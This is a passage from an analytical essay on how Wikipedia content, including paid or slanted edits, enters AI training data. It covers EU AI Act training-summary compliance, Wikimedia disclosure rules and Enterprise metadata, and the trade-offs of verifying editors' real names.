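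Compliance has improved since enforcement became imminent. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries as of 12 January 2026, none from a major company. By early December, the lab's tracker listed 80, along with 46 models that the lab thought should have a summary but didn't. Kieran Maynard, who collects the summaries, points out that there is no official register. The lab complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most companies don't say which release of Common Crawl they used, although each release contains different pages.

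The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests about safety and transparency. Stricter enforcement could produce the missing lists of websites, but not snapshot dates or weights, because the template doesn't require them. The Commission also says that the AI Office won't check whether a company used any particular work.

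### Disclosure at the source

Wikipedia's own disclosure rules do little to identify paid writing in training data either. Under Wikimedia's terms of use, paid editors must name their employer and client on their user page, on the article's talk page or in the edit summary. None of these is part of the article, so when a developer extracts the article's text, the disclosure is lost and a paid consultant's paragraph looks the same as a volunteer's.

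Hidden paid editing is usually discovered years later, if at all. Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab says that once such edits enter the information stream, "it becomes really hard to claw it back". Reviewing a banned editor's past work would at least clean up future snapshots, and the ADL complained that nobody had done this systematically for the editors sanctioned over Israel. Wikipedia's volunteers already do similar reviews for copyright. When they find that an editor has repeatedly copied protected text, they list that person's substantial additions and check them one by one, and some of these reviews stay open for years. Reviewing for slant would take even longer, because reviewers are less likely to agree that a paragraph is unfair than that it is copied.

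Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's paid data service, is in a better position to pass this information on. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were customers too. These companies may not train on the feeds, since current articles are also useful for live lookup. The service's 2026 dataset already includes revision numbers, references and revert estimates.

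These signals have limits. The latest revision identifies only the last person to edit the page, not the author of each sentence. A low estimate means that other editors will probably leave the edit alone, but they will probably leave a skilful slant alone too. A developer could also use the references to look up each source in the editors' public list of ratings. That would flag a claim that relies on a deprecated tabloid, but the developer would also be adopting the editors' disputed judgements, including the one about the ADL.

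Many smaller developers don't use the paid service. Johnson and colleagues note that a free, cleaned Wikipedia dataset on the website Hugging Face had over 100,000 downloads in August 2024. The dataset gives the snapshot's date but no revision numbers. Adding them would be a simple way to give that information to many people who train models.

### Should editors have to prove who they are?

Some critics want to know who is behind the accounts. *How Anonymous Wikipedia Editors Influence Global Narratives — and AI Systems* (2026), published by The Cipher Brief and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American advocacy think tank, objects to Wikipedia's article on the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Wikipedia calls Al Jazeera "a Qatari news media organization" and names the Qatari government as its main funder. The Cipher Brief piece calls it a "state influence enterprise" and argues that the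 milder description is not accidental, given that anonymous volunteers write Wikipedia. Sanger argues that at least the most powerful editors should use their real names, because journalists do and can lose their reputations if they behave badly.

Checking editors' identities would make it much harder for one person to run several accounts, as the group that took over the Croatian Wikipedia did. It might also reveal when an administrator works for a company whose article they protect.

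But the same Al Jazeera article shows the danger of registering editors under their real names. The Cipher Brief itself mentions that Qatar punishes criticism of the Emir and his policies. Someone in Doha would take a serious risk by registering under a real name to make the article more critical, but not to make it more flattering. In March 2022, Belarusian police arrested Mark Bernstein, a prolific editor of the Russian Wikipedia, after a Telegram channel published his personal details over his edits about the war in Ukraine.

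Keeping the names confidential would reduce the risk but not remove it. In 2024, the Delhi High Court ordered the Wikimedia Foundation to disclose details of editors who had worked on the article about ANI, an Indian news agency that was suing the Foundation. If the Foundation held a verified name for every account, courts could order it to disclose those names and hackers could steal them.

Verification would probably also make Wikipedia's gaps worse, since an editor in Boston risks much less by registering than one in Minsk. Limiting it to senior editors, as Sanger suggests, protects most volunteers but could leave few people in repressive countries willing to become administrators. Verification might not have stopped the alleged work for Portland's clients, because a middleman can register under a real name and still hide who is paying. Baidu Baike required real names, but this did not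 make its articles on Tiananmen more complete.

Auditors mostly don't need editors' real names to audit a model. An account name, which Wikipedia already publishes, is enough to find the account's edits and see how much of its text was in the training data.

### What could an auditor conclude?

Developers have some legitimate reasons to keep their sources secret, since a detailed list helps competitors and may invite copyright lawsuits. Neither reason is very persuasive for Wikipedia, which anyone may copy. If a company disclosed the language editions, the snapshot dates, the cleaning program and the weights, outsiders could rebuild most of the rest from Wikipedia's public history, so the company wouldn't need to publish 170 million records. The disclosure would take about a page and probably offers the most for the least effort of all the remedies.

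Tracing and disclosing sources would make arguments about bias easier to check. At present, someone who believes that a banned group's edits have distorted a chatbot can cite only its answers as evidence, and the company can only deny the claim. If the company disclosed the dates of the source snapshots and the weights it gave them, both sides could agree on how much of the group's text the model was trained on. They could then decide whether that amount justifies an expensive training experiment.

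Developers could also misuse the records. If they dropped everything written by banned accounts, they would lose a lot of good text, and editors would have another reason to get their opponents banned. The records also can't directly show gaps in coverage, because an article that nobody wrote has no author or revision number.

They also do not show what a fair article would say. Critics and defenders of the opening sentence of "Zionism" could accept every entry in its record, including the administrator's ban on further discussion, and still disagree about whether the sentence belongs there. In the dam article, learning that Weirkeeper worked for the operator is a good reason to check what was left out, but the sentence about the electricity is accurate, and deleting it would make the article worse. Revision numbers cannot determine how much space the eleven villages should get next to that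 sentence.
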